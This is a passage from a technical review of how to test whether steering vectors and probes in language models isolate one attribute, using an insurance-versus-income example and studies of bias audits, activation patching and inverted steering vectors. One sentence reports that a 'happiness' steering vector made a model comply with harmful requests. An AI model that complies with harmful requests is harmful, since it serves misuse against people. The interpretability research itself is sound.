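The main weakness is that the coefficients cannot distinguish contamination from real overlap between directions. Suppose that in one model f_ins and f_inc are perpendicular, and the vector is contaminated: f_ins + 0.4 f_inc. In another model, f_ins and f_inc have a dot product of 0.4, and the vector is exactly f_ins, so its content is specific. Both vectors give coefficients of 1 and 0.4. Recomputing them from balanced profiles would distinguish them, because the income coefficient would drop to zero only for the first.

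Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, applied a similar test to facts about people and places. They trained probes to predict numbers such as a person's year of birth or the year their career began, then used partial correlation, which is the correlation between two quantities after adjusting both for a third. "Attribute fidelity" is the correlation between a probe's predictions and the attribute it was trained to predict, adjusted for a related attribute. "Attribute contamination" is the correlation between the predictions and the related attribute, adjusted for the one the probe was trained to predict.

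In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for the start of a career had a fidelity below 0.2 and a contamination by birth year above 0.4. So it mostly measured birth year, and it predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did. The birth-year probe had a fidelity above 0.3 and a contamination below 0.2. Among places, the probe for population was much less contaminated than the one for area.

Takagi and colleagues measured contamination by applying the career probe to activations from questions about birth years. Such questions probably make the birth year more prominent in the activations, so the figures might overstate how much of it the probe picks up when the question is about careers.

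Partial correlations are also harder to interpret than regression coefficients, because they measure the size of the contamination relative to the remaining noise, whereas regression coefficients measure the size itself. Without noise, the scores from f_ins + 0.4 f_inc and from f_ins + 0.01 f_inc would both have a partial correlation of 1 with income, because income accounts for everything that insurance leaves unexplained.

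The same tool can test an alternative explanation for a whole pattern of activations. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) examined 169 demographic groups in Mistral-7B, each defined by two attributes, such as education and income, to see whether groups that answer Pew surveys differently also have activations that are further apart. They did, but the pattern might only reflect how similar the words in the prompts are. Distances between those words, measured with a small sentence encoder, correlated with the survey differences at between 0.21 and 0.64. The correlation was highest for education and income, whose categories have a natural order.

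After adjusting for similarity in wording, Robbani still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six pairs of attributes. These came from a single attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The lowest of the five was for education and income. The sixth pair, race and religion, had a correlation of 0.23, which was not statistically significant. The adjustment covers only the similarity that this encoder measured, so a better encoder might account for more of the pattern.

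Another variant, *Conditional probing* (2021), measures what the activations add to an attribute the researcher already knows. It trains one probe on the known attribute alone and another on the attribute together with the activations, then compares their performance. In the 1,000 profiles, a patient's insurance status contains one bit of information, and knowing the income leaves 0.88 bits of it unexplained. An income-only direction would add no information beyond the known income, so it would fail the test. The vector f_ins + 0.4 f_inc would supply all 0.88 bits and pass, even though it also contains income. The test can therefore show that a vector contains insurance but not that it contains nothing else.

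### Random directions, shuffled labels and control tasks

Some common checks compare the vector with random directions, or with vectors recomputed many times after shuffling the insurance labels. Shuffling makes the average income equal in the two groups, apart from sampling error, so the shuffled vectors contain neither insurance nor income. They sort about 50% of new profiles correctly. The income-only direction sorts 70% correctly, which is more than 12 standard errors better than chance with 1,000 profiles. Beating shuffled labels therefore shows that the vector contains something related to insurance, but that could be income alone.

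*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a well-known precursor to these checks, but its purpose was to test whether a probe reads grammar from a model's activations or learns the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag.

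Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the network could have reached its accuracy largely by memorising words. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

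*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only memorises. A control task for insurance would have a related limit. The researcher could randomly assign "insured" or "uninsured" to each occupation, so that all dental office managers get one label and all farm workers another. A low score would show that the probe can't easily memorise occupations. But the control would not test for income, because the random labels would have no systematic relation to it.

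A better baseline keeps the labels' association with income and removes the one with insurance. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) does this for medical classifiers by shuffling the labels separately within each level of the confounder. In the example, the researcher shuffles the insurance labels separately among high earners and low earners. 70% of the high earners still have the label "insured", so income predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicted the real ones. A vector recomputed from the shuffled labels sorts 70% of profiles correctly. The real vector now needs an accuracy above 70% instead of 50% to pass, and the income-only direction fails.

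*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) also uses the shuffled results to measure confounding. If shuffling within groups gives 70% and ordinary shuffling gives 50%, the algorithm has learned to use income. This measure isn't exact. Insurance is more common among high earners, so after shuffling within groups, 58% of the patients labeled "insured" really have insurance, compared with 42% of the others. The recomputed vector is therefore 0.16 f_ins + 0.4 f_inc on average, rather than 0.4 f_inc. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) proves that this bias is general. It equals the target's own effect times the square of the association between target and confounder, which here is 0.4² = 0.16.

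*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUC (the ranking score AxBench uses for detection) of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the probes could still contain a position component, just as f_ins + 0.4 f_inc beats the 70% baseline with its income component intact.

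### A demographic signal with several controls

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, combined several of these checks. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles, one for each pairing of 45 prompts with six personas. The personas crossed nationality (British or Chinese) with three combinations of academic role and language of instruction. Role, language of instruction and topic were therefore balanced across the two nationalities. The researchers averaged the activations over the generated text and trained a linear probe to predict the persona's nationality.

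| Check | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe at the best layer, cross-validated | 96.8% |
| Same probe on 54 held-out texts | 100% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 49.9% |
| Classifier using the words of the generated text | 37.1% |
| Probe trained on one family of prompts, tested on another | 58.9% to 93.3% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the nationality signal can't be explained by prompt wording or shared vocabulary alone. The strongest evidence is the balanced design, which removes the differences in role and language by construction. Transfer between prompt families also supports the conclusion, with accuracy above 84% in five of the six combinations.

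The other two controls are less informative. Jackson and colleagues report a selectivity of 0.469, which is the real accuracy minus the accuracy with shuffled labels. But a probe trained on completely shuffled labels learns nothing that applies to new texts, so with two equal groups the baseline is always about 50%. Hewitt and Liang instead give each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe that memorises the tags does well on new sentences too.

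The word classifier's 37.1% is below chance, which is odd for two equal groups. This is possibly because the same prompt produced similar texts for both nationalities, so a classifier that matched each text to the most similar training text would often choose the wrong nationality. If so, the low figure partly reflects how the texts were divided, and the words may contain more information than it suggests.

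The probe might detect only a trace of the instruction and nothing about British or Chinese academic writing, because the persona in the prompt specifies the nationality and every later token can draw on the prompt. None of the controls rules out this explanation, which is the simplest alternative. The probe transferred between families of prompts, but they all used the same personas. Jackson and colleagues found no significant differences between the nationalities in the grammar or hedging of the full sentences. That result fits this explanation, but it also fits theirs, that the model represents cultural patterns that barely appear in its output. They acknowledge that they can't claim the model uses the signal, because they made no intervention.

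### Vectors that detect a concept and steer against it

A signal that a probe can detect may have little influence on the output. When Robbani replaced the entire identity in a prompt, Mistral-7B's predicted survey answers changed by less than 2% of their error.

Some directions are useful for detection even though the network hardly uses them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that least-squares probes without a penalty on large weights are especially at risk of finding such directions, because they put much of their weight on directions in which the activations barely vary. Differences in means should be less prone to this, because they are proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label, which is almost zero along those directions.

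Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found difference-in-means vectors that detect a concept very well but reliably push the model away from it when used for steering. They computed a difference in means for the output of each attention head in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The five concepts were accepting correction, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. They kept the heads with an AUC above 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness) and steered with each one separately, at more than 40 strengths.

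For every model and concept, Torop and colleagues selected three inverted vectors and three that worked normally, 45 of each in total. One inverted vector, for wealth-seeking in Qwen, had an AUC of 0.97, but the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the vector's strength rose. Tan and colleagues had already found individual questions on which steering backfired, but these vectors backfire on average. Torop and colleagues picked the strongest cases, so the 45 inverted vectors don't show how common inversion is.

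Belrose's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only linear readouts of the edited activation, and an attention head's output passes through many later layers.

Contamination alone could also reverse a vector's effect. Suppose the model's estimate of whether Medicaid pays for a patient's care rises by 1 for each unit of f_ins (insurance) and falls by 3 for each unit of f_inc (high income). Adding f_ins + 0.4 f_inc would then change the estimate by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Torop and colleagues don't test whether co-varying attributes explain their inverted vectors.

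Torop and colleagues provide a check that requires no generated text. The researcher steers one head and looks at the later heads that also detect the concept. If their activations move towards the concept as steering strength rises, the vector probably works normally, and if they move away, it is probably inverted. To measure this, Torop and colleagues divide the average shift in each later head's score by the normal spread of that score, find the slope of the result against steering strength, and average the slopes over the later heads. The sign of this average classified 81% of the 90 vectors correctly, and the average itself had an AUC of 0.91.

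They then used the sign to improve Inference-Time Intervention, a method that steers the heads with the highest AUC together. Reversing the vectors for heads with a negative average effect improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. These widespread gains suggest that inverted vectors are not rare among the heads that detect a concept best. But the check covers only the sign of the effect, so a vector that steers insurance in the right direction can still steer income too.

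### Which test catches which source

The four sources of co-variation affect these tests differently, but no single test identifies the source. The table assumes that the test profiles state every attribute and that the contaminant is income. Its last column uses a Medicaid vector as the example, where the eligibility rule leaves almost no high earners on Medicaid.

| Test | Unbalanced extraction set | Income inferred by the model | Overlapping directions | Overlap by rule |
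|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with an income vector | Higher cosine | Higher cosine | Higher cosine | Higher cosine |
| Held-out classification | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Conflict cases | Caught if income outweighs insurance | Caught if income outweighs insurance | Caught if income outweighs insurance | Too few cases of one kind |
| Regression on all attributes | Caught | Caught | Caught, but looks like contamination | Uncertain coefficients |
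| Random directions or shuffled labels | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Labels shuffled within income groups | Caught if the vector contains only income | Caught if the vector contains only income | Missed | Tests low earners only |

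## Tests on the model's answers

A vector can pass every check on activations and still change the model's answers unexpectedly, because the later layers can respond to it in ways that a dot product doesn't measure. To find out what a vector does, the researcher has to steer with it and compare the answers.

### Asking about other attributes

The most direct test is to steer along the insurance vector and ask the model about attributes the vector should not affect. The researcher gives the model Luis's profile, adds the vector, and asks separately whether he has insurance, is well paid, has a degree and lives in a city. For each question, she records how the probability of "yes" changes.

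Probabilities near 0 or 1 have little room to move, so it is better to measure changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as one from 95% to 98%. Stronger steering moves every answer further, so she should compare vectors at strengths that move the insurance answer equally. The steered profile should leave insurance out, because the model may otherwise follow the words "no health insurance" instead of the vector.

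Suppose the answer about pay rises. The vector may contain income, or the model may infer higher pay from insurance, as it would if the vector were pure. Two comparisons help to separate these explanations:

- **Edit only the insurance statement.** Without steering, the researcher changes "has no health insurance" to "has health insurance" and measures the shift in the income answer. This is the shift that the model's own inference produces. If steering produces a larger one, the excess is probably contamination.
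- **State the income.** She adds Luis's wage to the profile and repeats both runs. The model no longer has to guess his pay, so the edit should have almost no effect on the income answer. If steering still has an effect, inference is an unlikely explanation.

In the invented example from earlier, the income answer has a weight of 0.2 on insurance and 1 on the activation's income coordinate when the profile gives no wage. Suppose that when the profile states his wage, the model mostly reads the answer from the text, and these weights fall to 0 and 0.1. The number of follow-up visits keeps its weights of 1 and 0.5.

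| Change | Insurance answer | Income answer, no wage stated | Income answer, wage stated | Follow-up visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the insurance statement | +1 | +0.2 | 0 | +1 |
| Add f_ins | +1 | +0.2 | 0 | +1 |
| Add f_ins + 0.4 f_inc | +1 | +0.6 | +0.04 | +1.2 |

With no wage stated, the contaminated vector moves the income answer three times as far as the edit does. With a wage stated, the vector moves the answer by only 0.04, which the researcher could easily mistake for noise. But the vector still adds too many visits. Stating the wage removes the inference but also makes the income question less sensitive, so she should compare the recommendations as well.

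The edit also helps separate overlap between the model's directions from imbalance in the extraction set, which the regression on activations could not do. If the model's insurance and income directions overlap, editing the text moves the activation along both, just as adding f_ins does. The overlap therefore appears in both runs and cancels in the comparison, leaving mainly the part of the vector that came from an unbalanced extraction set.

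However, a vector that matches the edit can still include information about income that the model inferred from insurance. This is a problem only if the researcher wants the direct effect rather than the total effect.

### Cause and isolate scores

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of questioning into a benchmark. It tests whether methods can find the part of an activation that encodes one attribute of a city, Nobel laureate, verb, physical object or occupation. The experiments used Llama2-7B, which is now an old model.

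The test is a form of activation patching. For example, suppose a method claims to have found the part of an activation that encodes a city's continent. While the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", the experimenter replaces that part with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". She then makes the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". The scores are

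cause = share of questions about the target attribute whose answers change to the new value

isolate = share of questions about other attributes whose answers stay correct

disentangle = (cause + isolate) / 2

If the model knew the answers, an intervention that did nothing would have a cause score of 0 and an isolate score of 1. An average near 50% is therefore not evidence of success by itself, so it helps to look at the two scores separately.

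| Method | New entities | New prompt wording |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS learns directions by training on the answers the model gives after patching. A multi-task version, introduced by Huang and colleagues, also trains the directions so that patching them doesn't change other attributes. This extra training made the largest difference on prompts with new wording. Huang and colleagues did not test difference in means, but its formula, like the original DAS, includes nothing to keep other attributes unchanged.

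Replacing more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolate score, so more effective interventions were often less specific. The isolate score also depended on the layer. For a city's country, the isolate score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A researcher who chooses a steering vector's layer only by how well it steers insurance could therefore miss a layer with fewer off-target effects.

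Even multi-task DAS could not change a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without changing its longitude, although it could separate language from continent. The same pairs were difficult to separate with all five supervised methods, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model or the attributes.

The isolate score penalises a reasonable inference. If Paris were in Japan, people there would probably speak Japanese, so a model that changes both answers may be reasoning correctly. In steering-vector terms, isolate measures whether an intervention is specific in its answers, not in its effect. For patient profiles, a fairer score would be the share of the model's other answers that match those it gives when only the insurance is edited in the text.

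### Steering what a model believes about its user

No published study appears to have extracted an insurance vector and measured how far it shifts income or education. The closest evidence is from *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which steered a model's beliefs about its user. The 13 attributes it covers include income, education, gender and continent, and traits such as trust in AI.

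Holmov and colleagues took their labels from the model's own answers. After a conversation, the model answered multiple-choice questions about the user, in several wordings and with the options in rotating order. They then trained a compressor that reduced the activation to 128 numbers. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, had to reproduce the first copy's answers from those numbers alone. To steer the model, they took the difference in mean compressed activation between two beliefs about the user, such as low and high income, and wrote it back into the model.

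| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Target attribute, compressed vector | 78% |
| Target attribute, ordinary difference in means | 21% |
| Target attribute, random vector of the same length | 13% |
| The 12 other attributes, compressed vector | 37% on average |

The vector changes its target about twice as often as it changes anything else, but its off-target rate of 37% is still high. In RAVEL's terms, these figures would very roughly be a cause score of 0.78 and an isolate score of 0.63.

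It is unclear how much of the 37% is contamination. The training texts were about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, and Holmov and colleagues don't mention balancing user attributes across them. Users the model infers are high earners could therefore also differ from other users in education or writing style. Raising the model's estimate of a user's income might also make it more likely to infer that the user has a university degree, and the study didn't edit the text to measure how large this effect would be.

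Two features of the experiment probably raised the figure. First, Holmov and colleagues chose the steering strength that changed the target most often. Second, the steering directions for four of the attributes (intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and interaction style) have an average cosine of 0.91, so steering one almost certainly moves the other three.

The study also reveals a weakness of comparing steering with text edits. Probes trained on explicit statements, such as "I don't have much money", scored 0.99 on similar statements in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.43 on beliefs the model had formed in natural conversations. (The score is macro-F1, which averages performance over the possible values of an attribute. Guessing would give about 0.34.) Probes trained on the natural beliefs scored about 0.7 on both. A model may therefore represent a stated attribute differently from one it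 has inferred. If so, an edit that states Luis's insurance is a good benchmark for vectors from profiles that state insurance, but a poorer one for vectors from conversations that only imply it.

### Feature steering and social bias

Anthropic had already seen off-target effects in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined whether turning the model's features up or down could reduce social bias. An earlier demonstration had been encouraging, since turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge.

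One of the features responded to awareness of gender bias. The prompts in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) include an unfinished sentence about asking a nurse a question, where the choice of "he" or "she" can reveal a stereotype. Steering with the gender-bias feature also made age bias worse. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) cites this result, and a "happiness" vector that made a model comply with harmful requests, as evidence that one direction often combines several concepts.

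That reading is plausible, but the feature might also have been specific, and later layers might have responded to it in a way that affected age. Either way, the age result shows why off-target questions should cover attributes that nobody expects to be related. In the insurance example, the researcher would naturally ask about income but might not think to ask about age or ethnicity.

More recent work on health care is also discouraging. In their autoencoder study, Ahsan and Wallace found that a latent for Black patients also responded to incarceration. They conclude that such latents can help identify a model's reliance on race, but that steering with them is only marginally useful for reducing bias in realistic tasks.

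### Random vectors as a control

Some effects of steering would occur with any disturbance of the same size. The clearest example is from a study of medical triage, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether interventions could correct a model that missed urgent cases. The study used 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had labelled as hazards.

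One of their models, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which a researcher can set by hand. For each case, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and set them to various levels. Setting them to zero worked best of the levels they tried. These are the results on the cases that doctors had written for the study:

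| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 25 of 47 (53.2%) |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 (30.6%) | 29 of 47 (61.7%) |

In the second row, random concepts corrected more answers than the 17 corrected by hazard concepts, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). The 17 corrections therefore don't show that hazard concepts influence triage. Some answers may have changed even without an intervention, because the baseline answers were randomly sampled and the paper mentions deterministic output only for later experiments with another model. A second unsteered run would show how many answers change by chance.

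For the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, Basu and colleagues tested a difference in means. They subtracted the average activation for hazards the model had missed from the average for hazards it had detected, and scaled the result to length 1. At strength 1, this vector corrected 5 of 79 missed hazards and lost 5 of 65 correct detections, while a random direction corrected 7 and lost 7. At strength 5, the vector had a net gain of 10 cases and the random direction a net loss of 6. The best result was at strength 10, with 19 corrected and 4 lost, but they ran out of computing time for the matching control. The vector probably does more than a random direction at high strengths, though a comparison at strength 1 alone would not have shown this.

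It is less clear what the vector represents. Its cosine with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases was only 0.50. If the model misses some kinds of emergency more often than others, the vector will encode the kind of emergency as well as the model's readiness to raise an alarm. It might also encode phrasing, because Basu and colleagues scored answers by keyword. A more flexible scoring rule raised the unsteered model's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so some answers scored as misses did contain warnings, but in words the keywords didn't catch. A vector that changed only the wording could seem to correct these answers.

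A random vector used as a control should have the same length as the steering vector. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this control for vectors that represent a language. On a set of mathematics problems in 12 languages, the correct language vectors scored 65.87 and random vectors of equal length scored 62.43. The correct vectors scored higher in 10 of the 12 languages, but the average margin was modest. On another benchmark, the paper compares the language vectors with random vectors of length 1, a weaker control if the language vectors are longer.

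Some models' answers are easier to change than others', so a control run on one model can't be used for another. Random vectors changed 13% of the target answers in Holmov and colleagues' Llama model but 27% in Qwen3-8B. In OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary difference in means changed 21% of answers and random vectors changed 15%. A stricter comparison, with the best of three random draws, showed no significant difference.

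Even a perfect random control does not test for contamination. A random vector has almost no income component, so f_ins + 0.4 f_inc will have a much larger effect. A better control is the vector computed after shuffling the insurance labels within income groups, which in the 1,000 profiles is 0.16 f_ins + 0.4 f_inc. With weights of 1 for insurance and 0.5 for income, adding this vector would change the number of follow-up visits by 0.36, compared with 1.2 for the real vector. The difference of 0.84 comes from insurance alone. If the model did not represent insurance, both vectors would be 0.4 f_inc and have the same effect.

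### An audit of gender and race bias

The audit by Cyberey and colleagues, which uses deliberately broad gender and race vectors, is the most extensive attempt to validate steering vectors by their effect on decisions. It covers four simulated tasks:

| Task | What the model reads | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | A defendant's statement, in one of two dialects | Rates of conviction and of the death penalty |
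| Credit scoring | One of 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 variables | Probability of "bad" credit |
| University admission | Grades, activities, recommendation letters and first name | Probability of acceptance |
| Medical diagnosis | A multiple-choice exam question about a patient | Probability of the correct answer |

The tests covered three general models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and one specialised model each for law (Saul-7B), finance (Fin-Llama3) and medicine (Med-Llama3). The vectors use the weighted method from the earlier gender study by Cyberey and colleagues, which gives more weight to texts that the model itself associates strongly with one group.

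The test first removes explicit mentions of gender or race from each prompt. It then moves the activation to a neutral position along the vector and adds the vector with a strength λ between −1 (masculine, or white) and 1 (feminine, or black). The bias score is the slope of the outcome against λ. For comparison, the test also edits the prompt and takes the difference in outcomes between the two groups.

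In admissions and medicine, most models showed a difference of less than one percentage point by either method. So steering does not find large biases everywhere. In credit scoring, it often found more bias than explicit edits did. A negative score means that the model predicts bad credit less often for women:

| Model | Vector from gendered sentences | Vector from identity texts | Explicit gender in the prompt | Almost exclusively male or female names | Names at least 60% one gender |
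|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −0.54 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −0.50 |
| Fin-Llama3 | −3.66 | −2.15 | +1.10 | −1.84 | −0.23 |

Qwen's scores all lie between about −0.6 and −1.8, but its values for the identity vector and the explicit edit are swapped between two of the paper's tables.

Cyberey and colleagues argue that the results with gendered names confirm the steering result. Stating the gender changed Llama's prediction by only 0.69 points, but strongly gendered names changed it by 4.26, close to the 5.11 from steering. This is good evidence that text can produce a gender difference of the same sign as steering does, especially for Fin-Llama3, where stating the gender produced a difference of the opposite sign.

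The match in size is less convincing. The steering score is the effect of one unit of λ, and the full range from masculine to feminine is two units, so a complete switch would change Llama's prediction by about 10 points. Names also differ in more than gender. When Cyberey and colleagues included names that are at least 90% one gender, Llama's score shrank from −4.26 to −1.26, although a name that is 95% female is hardly ambiguous. Names given to only one sex may also differ from other names in ethnicity or generation, which could account for some of the larger score.

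The trial task is harder to interpret. The scores below are for conviction, and a positive score means that the model convicts black defendants more often:

| Model | Vector from dialects | Vector from identity texts | Defendant's dialect | Race stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.21 | 2.69 | −1.41 | −14.44 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.61 | 6.39 | −0.29 | −7.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.25 | 1.75 | −1.88 | −6.35 |
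| Saul-7B | 19.66 | 4.62 | 2.91 | −14.70 |

Steering towards the black end of the vector raised convictions in every model, but stating that the defendant was black lowered them. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that models often associate a sentence with a different group than the dataset's label does. Alternatively, training may have made the models more cautious when a prompt states someone's race. Under either explanation, the vectors are not specific in effect when judged against changing only the stated race. An auditor looking for hidden bias may reasonably use a different standard, but she then needs other evidence that the vector represents race rather than, for example, informal speech.

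### When two vectors agree

Cyberey and colleagues treat the similar scores from different datasets as evidence of robustness. One gender vector comes from stereotyped sentences written by ChatGPT, and the other from texts that people wrote from the perspective of their own and other racial identities, labeled by the writer's gender. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.97, and their scores for Llama's credit decisions are −5.11 and −4.82. Because the sources are so different, this agreement makes it unlikely that the result depends on a quirk of one dataset.

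But this agreement is weak evidence that the vectors contain only gender, because two datasets can share a contaminant. Suppose one set of patient profiles gives f_ins + 0.4 f_inc and another gives f_ins + 0.5 f_inc. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.997. If f_ins adds 1 follow-up visit and f_inc adds 0.5, the vectors add 1.2 and 1.25 visits, so they overstate the effect of insurance by 20% and 25%. A cosine of 0.97 also doesn't rule out contamination in only one vector, since f_ins and f_ins + 0.25 f_inc have that cosine.

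Shared contamination is plausible in the audit because the weights come from the model's own associations. If the model associates femininity with caring jobs, texts that mention those jobs could get more weight in both datasets. As with Kuli's split by speaker, agreement would be more informative if the datasets differed in the suspected contaminant, for example, if one linked women with caring jobs and the other with engineering.

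Disagreement between two vectors for the same attribute is more informative than agreement. For Saul-7B, the dialect vector gives a conviction score of 19.66 and the identity vector gives 4.62, so they can't both be accurate measures of the same effect. The paper notes that the vectors come from different layers and have different scales, which could account for the gap. The dialect vector might also contain slang or informality, which the defendants' statements share. In admissions, Llama's two race vectors give scores with opposite signs (−0.15 and 0.25) despite a cosine of 0.84, but both scores are so small that this could be noise.

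### What the check on other inputs can detect

Cyberey and colleagues also tested whether steering along gender disturbs the model's use of legitimate inputs, such as credit history. For each input x_i, they computed the first-order Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in the output y that the input accounts for by itself:

S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

For example, suppose a model recommends 0.5 more visits for high earners and 1 more for patients with severe symptoms. If each attribute appears independently in half of the profiles, income contributes a variance of 0.0625 and symptoms contribute 0.25, so the indices are 0.2 and 0.8.

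In credit scoring, Cyberey and colleagues report the five most influential variables for each model. Steering with either gender vector changed these variables' indices by at most 0.01, while stating the gender changed them by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07. The researchers conclude that steering isolates gender effectively.

Whether that follows depends on what kinds of contamination the check can detect. The paper does not work this out, but the answer can be derived from its equations if the output is a linear readout of the steered activation, y = β·h + α. (The paper itself uses a linear picture of this kind to explain what invariance to gender means.) Let v be the steering vector, v̂ the same vector scaled to length 1, and ρ(x) the distance along v̂ between input x and the neutral position. The steered activation is h − ρ(x) v̂ + λv, so the steered output is

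y′ = y − ρ(x) (β·v̂) + λ (β·v)

The last term, the effect of adding the vector, is the same for every input. Adding a constant to every output changes neither variance in the Sobol' index, so the index stays the same whatever v contains. If an auditor added a pure income vector to every patient's activation, every recommendation would rise by the same amount, and income's index would still be 0.2.

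Only the middle term, from removing the existing component, can change an index, because ρ(x) differs between inputs. If attribute k moves an activation by f_k, removal changes its effect on the output from β·f_k to

β·f_k − (β·v) × (f_k·v)/(v·v)

The factor β·v is the bias score, and the other factor is how far the attribute moves an activation along v. In the insurance example, β is (1, 0.5) and v is (1, 0.4), so removing v reduces the effect of income from 0.5 to 0.5 − 1.2 × 0.4/1.16 = 0.09. Income's index drops from 0.20 to below 0.01, whereas removing the pure insurance direction would leave it at 0.20. The check can therefore reveal that v is contaminated, but only when v is removed.

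The small changes in the audit are therefore evidence that the gender vectors barely overlap with the directions for credit history and the other main variables, but there is much that the check cannot detect.

The index is insensitive to variables that the model hardly uses. Suppose that a typically female job moves an activation by 0.2 of the gender vector's length. With Llama's score of −5.11, removing the gender vector would change the job's effect on predicted bad credit by about one percentage point. Suppose also that predictions vary between applicants with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that each variable is a yes-or-no attribute that half of the applicants have. If Llama had ignored jobs before the removal, the index for jobs would rise from 0 to only 0.001. The same overlap would change the index for credit history, which starts at 0.33, by about 0.03. The paper lists job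 only for Fin-Llama3, where its index was 0.10 both before and after steering.

The check also can't detect attributes that the profiles never mention. The gender vector comes from sentences about stereotyped traits, such as being caring or assertive, which a loan application doesn't include. These traits have no index to change, but adding the vector could still add them to every applicant, which could account for part of the −5.11.

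The derivation is approximate, because the real output is a probability and the later layers are not linear. Adding the vector could therefore change the indices somewhat, but shifts of a few percentage points should not change them much. Stating a gender in every prompt also moves all the outputs by similar amounts, so the small changes after explicit edits are weak evidence about isolation too.

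The limit of 0.01 does not hold in the admissions task. In Ministral-8B, the race vector from dialects lowered the index for an applicant's grades from 0.63 without steering to 0.58. Stating gender and race explicitly changed the index slightly more, raising it to 0.69.

As a positive control, an auditor could add a job vector to the gender vector in known, increasing amounts until the indices change. This would show how much contamination the check can detect. If a large amount changed the score for women but not the indices, the original result would be no reason to rule out contamination by occupation.

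## Methods for separating the target from co-varying attributes

A researcher who finds that her insurance vector also encodes income can change the profiles and recompute the vector, or keep the vector and correct it. Changing the profiles is usually better because they contain information about how often insurance and income occur together, which the finished vector lacks.

### Comparing patients with equal incomes

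The simplest repair is to subtract within income groups. In the 1,000 profiles, 350 of the 500 insured patients and 150 of the 500 uninsured patients have high incomes. Leaving out the constant b and the noise, the additive formula gives

high earners: (f_ins + f_inc) − f_inc = f_ins

low earners: f_ins − 0 = f_ins

The average of the two differences is f_ins, whereas the ordinary difference in means was f_ins + 0.4 f_inc.

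Balancing the cells gives the same result. The researcher discards profiles at random until 150 remain for each combination of insurance and income. Reweighting keeps every profile but counts some more than others:

weight = (share of all profiles at that income) / (share at that income within the patient's insurance group)

An insured high earner gets a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and an insured low earner gets 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, so high earners make up half of each weighted group.

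| Method | Vector | Noise in each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difference in means | f_ins + 0.4 f_inc | 0.063σ |
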